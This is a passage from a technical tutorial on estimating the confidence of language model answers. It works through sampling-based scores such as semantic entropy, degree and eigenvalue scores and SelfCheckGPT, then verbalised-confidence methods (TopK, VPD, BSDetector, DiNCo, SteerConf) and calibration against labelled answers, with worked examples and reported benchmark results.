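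Wrong answers tend to vary because a model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) compare the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". For Messi, "footballer" is far more likely than "carpenter", so repeated replies agree. For Smith, the distribution may be nearly flat, and each reply may name a different profession. The model names a profession even when none stands out, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) links this tendency to training that rewards fluent answers rather than well-judged refusals.

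Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulations" to mean answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Repeating the question can expose this kind of error, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

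### Collecting and comparing the answers

Most methods follow the same four steps:

1. Ask the question once at a low temperature. This reply is the answer to be judged. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1.
2. Ask the same question several more times at a higher temperature. They collected ten replies at a temperature of 1.
3. Compare the replies in pairs with an NLI model, a separate model that judges whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.
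4. Turn the results of the comparisons into one number.

The NLI model can be much smaller than the model under test, because comparing answers doesn't require the knowledge needed to produce them. A common choice is DeBERTa-large, which has about 0.4 billion parameters. The program puts the question in front of each answer, since "Paris" on its own is not a statement and can't entail anything.

Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. "1 October 1998" and "1998" therefore count as different, because only the first entails the second. To sort the answers into groups, called semantic sets, the program takes them in turn and compares each with the first member of every existing group. An answer joins a group if the entailment holds both ways, and starts a new group if it matches none. The France example has three semantic sets, and finding them takes five pairwise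 comparisons, each in both directions.

Lin and colleagues use a looser rule. They group two answers together if the NLI model gives entailment a higher probability than contradiction in both directions, even when "neutral" is the most likely label. Different studies can therefore group the same answers differently.

A user who can't set the temperature has to skip the first step and judge one of the ordinary replies. Lin and colleagues also tested this version by collecting 20 replies to each question and scoring each one as if it were the answer the user had received.

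### Scores for a set of answers

For the France example, let the similarity between two answers be 1 if they name the same city and 0 if they don't. The simplest score is the number of semantic sets, which is 3. This score doesn't depend on the sizes of the sets, so eighteen answers of Paris, one of Lyon and one of Marseille would also score 3.

Semantic entropy takes the sizes into account, because it is the entropy of the sets' shares of the replies. Shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give

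−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

Lin and colleagues proposed three other scores. The degree of an answer is the sum of its similarities to all m answers, including itself. Here the three Paris replies have a degree of 3 and the other two have a degree of 1. Dividing by m gives a confidence for each answer, which is 3/5 = 0.6 for Paris and 1/5 = 0.2 for Lyon. The corresponding uncertainty is

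U = Σ (m − degree) / m² = (2 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4) / 25 = 0.56

This is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers. Because each answer counts as similar to itself, even an answer with no similarity to any other has a confidence of 1/m.

The eigenvalue score treats the answers as points in a network, with links as strong as their similarity. Let W be the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix of degrees. The network's normalised Laplacian is L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), and if its eigenvalues are λ₁ to λₘ, the score is

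U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

The Laplacian has one eigenvalue of 0 for each part of the network that has no links to the rest. The eigenvalues here are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 3, which equals the number of sets. The two scores differ only when similarities can lie between 0 and 1.

Eccentricity maps the network using the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates, which places similar answers close together. An answer far from the average position gets low confidence, and a widely scattered set of answers gets high uncertainty. In the example, each Paris reply is 0.37 from the average position, while Lyon and Marseille are each 0.89 away. Lin and colleagues combine the distances by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.41. Wang and Zhang take the mean distance, which gives 0.58, so eccentricities from different programs may not be comparable.

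If the answer being judged were Lyon, only degree confidence and eccentricity confidence would fall. Even the degree confidence of 0.6 is just a share of the replies, so the user still has to find out how often answers with that share are correct.

### Semantic entropy with and without token probabilities

The original semantic entropy (Kuhn et al., 2023) requires more than query access because it adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the replies in each set. Suppose the three Paris replies are worded differently and have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, while Lyon has 0.15 and Marseille 0.05. Dividing by the total of 0.80 gives shares of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the entropy is 0.70 instead of 0.95. The token probabilities show that Marseille was an unlikely draw, which a count of five replies can't show.

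In practice the calculation uses the average log-probability per token, because otherwise long answers would look improbable just because they are long. Farquhar and colleagues admit that this correction has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in some experiments.

For models that return only text, the paper proposes discrete semantic entropy, which uses the share of replies in each set. The value of 0.95 comes from this version. In the paper's tests, it performed about as well as the original, so a user with query access seems to lose little by counting replies.

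### Answers that partly agree

Grouping answers into semantic sets requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The program put the year and the full date in different sets, so the entropy was high even though the replies were compatible.

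Graded similarity reduces this problem. Suppose the fourth reply in the France example is "the Paris region" instead of Lyon, and its similarity to each Paris reply is 0.5. The reply still forms its own set, so the number of sets and the semantic entropy stay the same, but the other scores change.

| Score | Fourth reply is Lyon | Fourth reply is "the Paris region" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | 3 | 3 |
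| Semantic entropy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Degree uncertainty | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Degree confidence in Paris | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Eigenvalue score | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The score in the last row comes from *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The method puts the similarities in a matrix, called a kernel, and scales it so that the diagonal sums to 1. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ log λ, over the matrix's eigenvalues λ. When the fourth reply is Lyon, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the result equals the semantic entropy. When the fourth reply is "the Paris region", the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.66, 0.20 and 0.14, and the entropy falls to 0.86. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping of the answers, some kernel reproduces the semantic entropy.

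The kernel in the table contains the similarities themselves. Nikitin and colleagues prefer to derive the kernel from a network of answers. For each direction of a comparison, entailment adds 1 to the strength of the link between two answers, a neutral verdict adds 0.5 and a contradiction adds nothing. The kernel is e^(−tL), where L is now the unnormalised Laplacian D − W. This formula describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links in time t, so two answers can be similar through a third even if they have no direct link.

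The method beat semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations of models and datasets tested. With Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.77 for discrete semantic entropy to 0.84 on TriviaQA, and from 0.71 to 0.78 on Natural Questions. With Falcon 40B, it rose from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.77 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, both well within the margin of error. The comparison did not include Lin and colleagues' scores, which also use graded similarity, so the gains may come from the grading and not from the kernel.

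### Checking a long answer sentence by sentence

A long answer may contain ten facts, and another reply may agree with eight of them. SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, therefore compares each sentence of the answer with several complete replies. In the NLI version, the score for a sentence r and replies S₁ to S_N is

score(r) = (1/N) Σ P(contradiction | r, Sₙ)

The probability is calculated from entailment and contradiction only, ignoring the neutral verdict. The score ranges from near 0 when the sentence fits the other replies to near 1 when it conflicts with them. If the answer being judged is "The capital of France is Paris", three of the five replies support it and two contradict it, so its score is about 0.4. This equals 1 minus the degree confidence of 0.6, but here the answer is separate from the five replies, so its agreement with itself isn't counted.

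Another version uses a language model instead of the NLI model to decide whether each reply supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that they had GPT-3 write. They collected 20 further replies for each passage. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured how well each method picked out these sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score 0.73, the share of sentences with errors. The NLI version scored 0.925 and the language-model version 0.934, compared with 0.875 for the best score that used GPT-3's own token probabilities. The results may not carry over to a model that makes far fewer errors.

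The SelfCheckGPT paper also tried to replace the missing token probabilities by running GPT-3's text through LLaMA, an open model. For whole passages, this approach reached a correlation with human ratings of at most 0.36, compared with 0.78 for the language-model version of SelfCheckGPT. Another model's probabilities are evidently a poor substitute, partly because models tend to word things differently.

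Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long answers. Two biographies of the same person may differ without disagreeing, because one discusses family and the other work. The researchers therefore had a language model split each biography into factual claims and write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the entropy of the answers, averaged over the six questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of them false, this ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true. The researchers identify question writing as the main source of errors, since some questions missed the point of the claim.

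### Comparing short answers without an NLI model

If the answer is a number or a letter, a program can extract it from each reply and compare the results directly. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, call the entropy of these extracted answers "answer instability". They collected five replies per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common answer as the model's final one. They tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 130 prompts, giving 520 combinations of prompt and model.

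All five answers agreed in 421 cases, and the final answer was wrong in 9.5% of these. In the other 99 cases it was wrong 61.6% of the time, so any disagreement was a strong warning of error. However, the method missed 40 of the 101 errors, because all five answers agreed in those cases.

The result includes 30 prompts that set a rule for the reply, such as listing three colors in a set format. Instability had an AUROC of 0.963 on these prompts, but only 0.680 on mathematics problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. The 0.963 has little practical use because the "answer" that the program extracted was whether the reply followed the rule. The same check decides whether the reply is correct, so anyone who has it can label the replies directly, without a confidence estimate.

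Arana and colleagues report that instability matched semantic entropy. But they formed the semantic sets by exact matching, which, as they acknowledge, makes the two scores practically the same for answers of this kind. So the study doesn't show that an NLI model is unnecessary for free text. If the three Paris replies in the France example were worded differently, exact matching would count five answers and the entropy would be 1.61, the highest possible with five replies. Asking for only the city's name would bring it back to 0.95.

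### Results of the early tests

Lin and colleagues tested their scores on TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions, with 20 replies per question from OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. The figures below are AUARCs for GPT-3.5, the one model they could access only through an API.

| Method | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 0.874 | 0.798 | 0.627 |
| Number of semantic sets | 0.932 | 0.807 | 0.689 |
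| Average ROUGE-L between replies | 0.947 | 0.866 | 0.734 |
| Degree | 0.950 | 0.886 | 0.744 |
| Eigenvalue | 0.952 | 0.888 | 0.752 |
| Eccentricity | 0.952 | 0.887 | 0.754 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.991 | 0.975 | 0.907 |

The three new scores performed almost equally well. They achieved about two thirds of the gain a perfect ranking would have over random rejection on TriviaQA, but less than half on Natural Questions. Counting semantic sets barely helped on CoQA. The scores did best with LLaMA on TriviaQA, where keeping the half of the questions with the lowest degree uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

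Lin and colleagues also scored each reply separately. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, degree confidence had an AUARC of 0.889, compared with 0.850 for the eigenvalue score, which is the same for every reply to a question. With LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 on the same dataset, the two AUARCs differed by at most 0.003. Scoring each reply separately probably made little difference there because those models' replies to a question were usually all correct or all wrong.

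Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets, including TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. They left out the passages that would have made the questions easy. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning counts differences in wording too, and had an AUROC of 0.691. A classifier trained on the models' internal states had 0.687, even though it used labelled answers and semantic entropy did not.

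All these models are now old. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, and found that the degree and eigenvalue scores did best overall. Ou, Liang and colleagues also report that a method's success depends on the type of task and on whether the model reasons before it answers. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods and found that none was consistently best.

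### Number of replies, temperature, similarity and cost

Lin and colleagues found that three replies help and that more usually help further. Manakul and colleagues found diminishing gains. With the language-model version of SelfCheckGPT, the correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.76 with four replies to 0.78 with twenty. Both results are averages over many questions, and the score for a single question is much less certain. If a model gives its main answer 60% of the time, the observed share has a standard error of 0.22 with five replies, 0.15 with ten and 0.11 with twenty. A model that gives its main answer 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of giving it in all of five replies, and about a one-in-ten chance of giving it in all of ten.

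Entropies from different numbers of replies aren't comparable. The maximum entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 for five replies and ln 10 = 2.30 for ten, and small samples tend to miss rare answers.

At a temperature of 0 the replies are practically identical, so every score in this section is useless. For a one-token answer, a temperature of T changes each probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). If the model's probabilities for Paris, Lyon and Marseille are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they become 0.71, 0.15 and 0.15 at 0.7, and the entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.81. At 0.1 the model almost always answers Paris. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings, but they were measuring how well it ranks questions. A cut-off such as "reject if the entropy is above 0.9" doesn't carry over from one temperature to another, or to a model whose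 provider fixes the temperature.

The measure of similarity mattered more in Lin and colleagues' tests than the formula applied to it. They mostly measured similarity as the probability of entailment, but also tried 1 minus the probability of contradiction. The second option fails when answers are vague. When asked why the plague in Athens was so devastating, a model gave replies such as "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds", which don't contradict each other, so the estimated uncertainty was low. With LLaMA on Natural Questions, the eigenvalue score had an AUARC of 0.404 with entailment and 0.370 with contradiction. Word overlap (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both answers) reached 0.401. A user may therefore lose little by doing without an NLI model when answers are only a few words long.

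SentenceBERT similarity, the cosine between two sentence vectors, is another option. Ten replies need only ten runs of SentenceBERT, compared with up to 90 runs of an NLI model. However, Wang and Zhang warn that replies can be close in overall meaning and still differ in a crucial detail. A general language model can also judge entailment. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters, but using it adds paid requests.

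Generating the replies usually takes longer than comparing them. On Lin and colleagues' machines, generating 20 replies took 2 to 11 seconds per question, and the 380 NLI comparisons between them took about 0.8 seconds. Getting one answer and ten further replies to each of ten thousand questions takes 110,000 requests, and a model that always reasons first will repeat its reasoning every time. The language-model version of SelfCheckGPT also sends a request to check each sentence against each reply. For a passage of eight sentences and 20 replies, that adds 160 requests, which is why Manakul and colleagues suggest the NLI version as the more practical choice.

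A user can collect replies once for a few hundred questions with known answers, compute the entropy, degree and eigenvalue scores from the same replies, and keep whichever score ranks the answers best.

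## Asking the model how confident it is

A user can ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be correct, which researchers call verbalised confidence. This costs less than asking the same question many times. An early example is *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), which trained GPT-3 to add a phrase such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers. The stated levels were well calibrated, though only moderately so on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Users of an API usually can't train the model in this way, so later methods rely on the prompt alone.

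### Four ways to ask

The table shows four instructions a user might add to the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?", each with an invented reply.

| Method | Instruction | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | Answer, then give the probability from 0 to 1 that you are right. | St. Louis, 0.9 |
| TopK, with K = 2 | Give your two likeliest answers and a probability for each. | St. Louis, 0.8; Chicago, 0.3 |
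| Verbalised probability distribution (VPD) | List up to four answers and "none of the above", with probabilities that sum to 1. | St. Louis, 0.7; Chicago, 0.2; none of the above, 0.1 |
| Hedging words | Answer, then choose "almost certain", "likely", "about even" or "unlikely". | St. Louis, likely |

The prompt often also tells the model to reason step by step first and to reply in a format that a program can read. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) includes complete TopK and VPD prompts of this kind.

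A single confidence number is the easiest to use, but the model may produce it without considering any other answer. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, see this as a cause of overconfidence. In the TopK method, from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), the model gives several possible answers with a probability for each, and the user keeps the answer with the highest probability. These probabilities may be inconsistent, however. In the table they sum to 1.1, but the total should not exceed 1 because only one of the two cities can be right.

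Wang and colleagues propose VPD as a remedy. Its "none of the above" option holds the total probability of all the answers that the model didn't list. Removing this option raised ECE on open-ended questions from 0.100 to 0.126 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.331 to 0.501 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The researchers also tried dropping the instruction about the sum and having a program divide each number by the total. This lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.718 to 0.674, so it seems better to have the model make the numbers add up itself.

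Hedging phrases must be converted into numbers. Tian and colleagues took some of their values from a survey of 123 people. Wang and Zhang list two other options: learning the values from labelled answers, or having another language model interpret the phrase in context. People disagree about some words, such as "possible", which some readers take to mean a probability near zero and others about 50% (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026). The same paper cites evidence that language models read a phrase as more confident when it accompanies a statement they rate as true. A model used as the interpreter could therefore mix its own opinion of the answer into the score.

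A user can also show the model the question and the answer in a new conversation and ask how likely the answer is to be right. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) call this self-probing in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. It works for any answer the user already has, whereas the prompts in the table may change the answer as well as add a confidence estimate.

### What the 2023 studies found

Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). Developers had trained these models on human feedback, which can worsen the calibration of their token probabilities. The researchers found that the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with an ECE about 50% lower.

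Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked five models for a single confidence score on eight datasets covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. The table gives the averages.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

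Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. The numbers from GPT-3 and Vicuna were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two studies are compatible, because a stated number can be better calibrated than a model's token probabilities and still be poor. Xiong and colleagues also used more tasks that require several steps of reasoning.

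When Xiong and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The ECE was only 0.064, but the confidence scores could not be used to find the mistakes because they were all the same.

### Measurements on newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers more recent models. The last column of the table gives the Brier score from forecasting the model's accuracy, a, for every answer. This score is a(1 − a), calculated here from the accuracies.

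| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The numbers from the first three models are clearly informative. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro are about as good as the constant forecast, and those from Flash-Lite are much worse. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

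The same models look far worse calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam reports a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the company's February 2026 figures as 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so it exaggerates the contrast with an ordinary ECE. Mistakes in the reference answers may also add to the contrast, since an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. The difference is so large that these two causes probably don't explain all of it.

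Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 suggest that the model's stated confidence hardly changes even when it gets many more questions wrong. They asked for a single confidence number on three multiple-choice tests, two medical and one general. Accuracy was 93.6%, 80.6% and 41.7%, and the ECE was 0.053, 0.172 and 0.564, respectively. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the average stated confidence was about 0.98 on every test.

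More recent models don't all behave like this. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on the plainly difficult task of naming the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated a mean confidence of 14.9%. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for only 18.1% of its answers, and 76.2% of those were right. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 13.9% and an accuracy of 10.9%. Gemini 4 Carbon was more overconfident, at 23.0% and 16.7%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated a mean confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

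Developers' models show a similar split when they answer questions using search and other tools. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at about 98 out of 100 for the great majority of its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary test and mildly overconfident in a harder version with buried evidence.

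Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its mean estimate was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. The estimates had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.092 for a constant forecast of 0.103. They still had some value for ranking, because more often than not the model gave a higher estimate to a conjecture that it resolved than to one that it didn't. Estimates like these have to be rescaled with labelled results before they can be used as probabilities.

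### BSDetector

Several methods combine the model's opinion of its answer with the agreement between replies. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, call theirs BSDetector. Its formula is

C = 0.7 O + 0.3 S

O measures how well the answer agrees with five further replies, which the model writes at a high temperature after reasoning step by step. Each reply's score is 0.8 times the probability, according to an NLI model, that it does not contradict the answer, plus 0.2 if the two are identical. O is the average of the five scores.

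S comes from two follow-up questions. The program shows the model its answer and asks whether it is "correct" (scored 1), "incorrect" (0) or "not sure" (0.5). It then asks whether the model is really sure and offers the same three choices. Chen and Mueller chose this format because requests for a rating from 0 to 100 nearly always produced numbers above 90.

Suppose the answer is "St. Louis", four of the five further replies are identical and the fifth is "Chicago", which the NLI model is certain contradicts it. O is then 4/5 = 0.8. If the model chooses "correct" and then "not sure", S is 0.75, and

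C = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785

The bonus for identical text suits short answers. If five full-sentence replies all have the same meaning as the answer but different wording, O can't exceed 0.8 and C can't exceed 0.86, however high the model rates its confidence. The paper also explains the weights the wrong way round. It recommends increasing the 0.7 when the user trusts the model's self-assessment more, but in the formula that weight applies to agreement.

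For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the follow-up questions alone had an AUROC of 0.655, a simpler measure of agreement had 0.689, and BSDetector, which combines the two kinds of signal, had 0.817. Part of BSDetector's gain comes from asking for step-by-step reasoning in the repeated replies. Without that request, its AUROC was 0.792.

### DiNCo

A model may rate a claim as likely partly because the user has just mentioned it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that knows nothing about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

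Their method, DiNCo (distractor-normalized coherence), has the model produce rival answers and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. If c(s) is the stated confidence in answer s and c(r) is the confidence in a rival r, the normalised confidence is

N = c(s) / max(1, c(s) + Σ c(r) u(r) v(r))

The weights u and v come from an NLI model. The weight u is lower for rivals that repeat one another, so "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" together count about once. The weight v is lower for rivals that don't contradict the original answer. The final score averages N with A, the share of sampled replies that agree with the answer:

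DiNCo = (A + N) / 2

Suppose the model gives 0.9 to St. Louis, 0.6 to Chicago and 0.3 to New York, and that both weights are 1 for each rival. The total is 1.8, so N is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5. If eight of ten replies name St. Louis, A is 0.8 and the final score is 0.65. If the rivals had received only 0.05 and 0, the total would be 0.95, so the formula would divide by 1, leaving N at 0.9 and the final score at 0.85.

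Dividing each rating by the total assumes that suggestibility inflates the ratings of all answers to a question by the same factor. Underlying probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, each multiplied by 1.8, would produce the three ratings in the example, and dividing by the total recovers the probabilities. The assumption would fail if the model had a strong false belief about one of the answers.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using ten candidate answers per question. The total confidence across candidates tended to be higher when the model's main answer was wrong, as the theory predicts. They measured confidence by the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", which a user with only query access can't see. Such a user can instead ask the model to list candidate answers and state its confidence in each as a number.

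Dividing by the total can also break ties between answers with the same rating, because the rivals' ratings differ from one question to another. Without this adjustment, many of Qwen3-8B's ratings were tied at the maximum, so even the strictest cut-off accepted 24% of the wrong answers.

### SteerConf

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) asks each question five times with different instructions about caution. The "very cautious" prompt tells the model to give low confidence to most of its answers, and the "very confident" prompt tells it to do the opposite. The "cautious", neutral and "confident" prompts fall between these two. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the wording, in which the "cautious" prompt warns against giving a wrong answer with high confidence and the "confident" prompt warns against giving a right answer with low confidence.

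Let μ be the mean of the five stated confidences, σ their standard deviation and A the share of replies that give the most common answer. The score is

C = μ × A × 1/(1 + σ/μ)

The last factor is 1 when the instructions make no difference to the stated confidence, and falls as the numbers spread out. Suppose the five numbers, from very cautious to very confident, are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and that four of the five replies name St. Louis. Then μ is 0.80, σ is 0.18 and the last factor is 0.82, so

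C = 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.52

No factor can exceed 1, so the score is never higher than the mean stated confidence. That suits an overconfident model, but it would make a cautious one, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in the authorship test, seem even less confident. The formula also uses the most common answer, even if the user received a different one. Someone could score a particular reply by replacing A with the share of replies that agree with it.

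Zhou and colleagues tested the prompts with GPT-3.5 on an object-counting task. With the neutral prompt, only half of the answers the model rated at 100% were right. With the very cautious prompt, about 90% of the answers it rated at 100% were right, as were about 10% of those it rated at 10%. Because SteerConf varies the prompt, it can be used even where the provider has fixed the temperature. BSDetector uses a different temperature for the further replies than for the original answer.

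### Is the number only a habit of speech?

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model trained on human text has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Wang and Zhang also worry that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) lists "learned rhetoric" among the limits of self-reported confidence.

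There is good evidence for this view. Xiong and colleagues point out that models' preference for multiples of five between 80% and 100% resembles how people state confidence. SteerConf works only because a sentence about caution can change the model's stated confidence without adding any facts about the question. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) found that models' hedging was a poor guide to how likely they were to give the same answer again. A model equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers should hedge both, but the models often didn't hedge in such cases.

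However, a habit of speech unrelated to the question couldn't produce AUROCs well above 0.5, or the results for Claude Opus 5.5. The stated confidence might still reflect how difficult a topic sounds rather than anything the model knows about its own answer. This matters to the user mainly when the questions change, since a cue such as an obscure topic may predict errors on one set of questions but not on another.

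Repeating the question gives a better confidence estimate than asking once, but much of the improvement comes from agreement among the answers rather than the model's stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's average AUROC on five datasets rose from 0.564 when they used a single stated confidence to 0.730 when they used the share of five replies that agreed. To test whether stated confidence adds anything, they weighted each reply by it. If four replies of St. Louis each have a confidence of 0.9 and one reply of Chicago has 0.4, the weighted share for St. Louis is 3.6/4.0 = 0.90 instead of 0.80. With GPT-4, weighting raised the AUROC on five of six datasets but cut it from 0.844 to 0.410 on GSM8K, leaving the average unchanged at 0.669.

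The order in which a model lists its candidate answers may be more reliable than the probabilities it states for them. Xiong and colleagues' Pair-Rank method uses only the order, and finds the probabilities that best explain it across several TopK replies. If the only candidates are St. Louis and Chicago, and St. Louis comes first in four of five replies, St. Louis gets 0.8 and Chicago gets 0.2. GPT-4's average ECE was 0.069 with Pair-Rank, compared with 0.120 with simple agreement, while the AUROC barely changed.

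VPD has the model compare several answers within one reply. A lower ECE is weak evidence that VPD extracts more information, because dividing the probability among several answers lowers the top number whether or not the model has any information about which is correct. AUROC is a better test. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 0.728 with a single number to 0.772 with VPD on HotpotQA, and from 0.551 to 0.656 on the hardest medical test. For GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, it rose by only about 0.02 on each.

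Comparison can also make the estimate worse. Wang and colleagues found that VPD lowered Qwen3-4B's AUROC on olympiad mathematics from 0.741 to 0.653, and its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%. They suggest that a step-by-step solution leads to one result and offers no natural alternatives to compare. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reports that, on question answering, scores from comparing sampled answers ranked right and wrong answers less well than separate judgements of each answer in five of six combinations of model and dataset. A model can pick the best of four candidates when all four are wrong, so a high comparative score may mean only that the other answers were worse.

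## Turning scores into a probability with labelled answers

A model can repeat the same mistake, so the share of its replies that agree on an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, answers given in at least 80% of GPT-4.1's replies were wrong 48% of the time. The figure was 50% for the smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

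The gap between how often sampled answers agree and how often they are correct varies with the model, the questions and the sampling settings, so no fixed formula turns agreement into a probability. A user with a few hundred labelled answers can measure the gap directly, and can use the same labels to correct the confidence stated in the model's output.

### A curve for one score

Suppose a user has correctness labels for 300 answers and has computed each answer's agreement from five replies. The counts below are invented.

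| Agreement | Labelled answers | Right | Share right | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 7 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 | 120 | 106 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The simplest conversion is to look up the share right in the matching row. But the row for 0.6 has only 50 answers, so its share has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. Logistic regression fits one curve to all 300 answers:

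P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s))

Here s is the agreement score, and w₀ + w₁s is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The best fit to these labels is about −2 + 4s. An agreement score of 0.2 gives log-odds of −1.2, or a probability of 0.23. A score of 0.6 gives log-odds of 0.4, or a probability of 0.60. Full agreement (s = 1) gives log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88.

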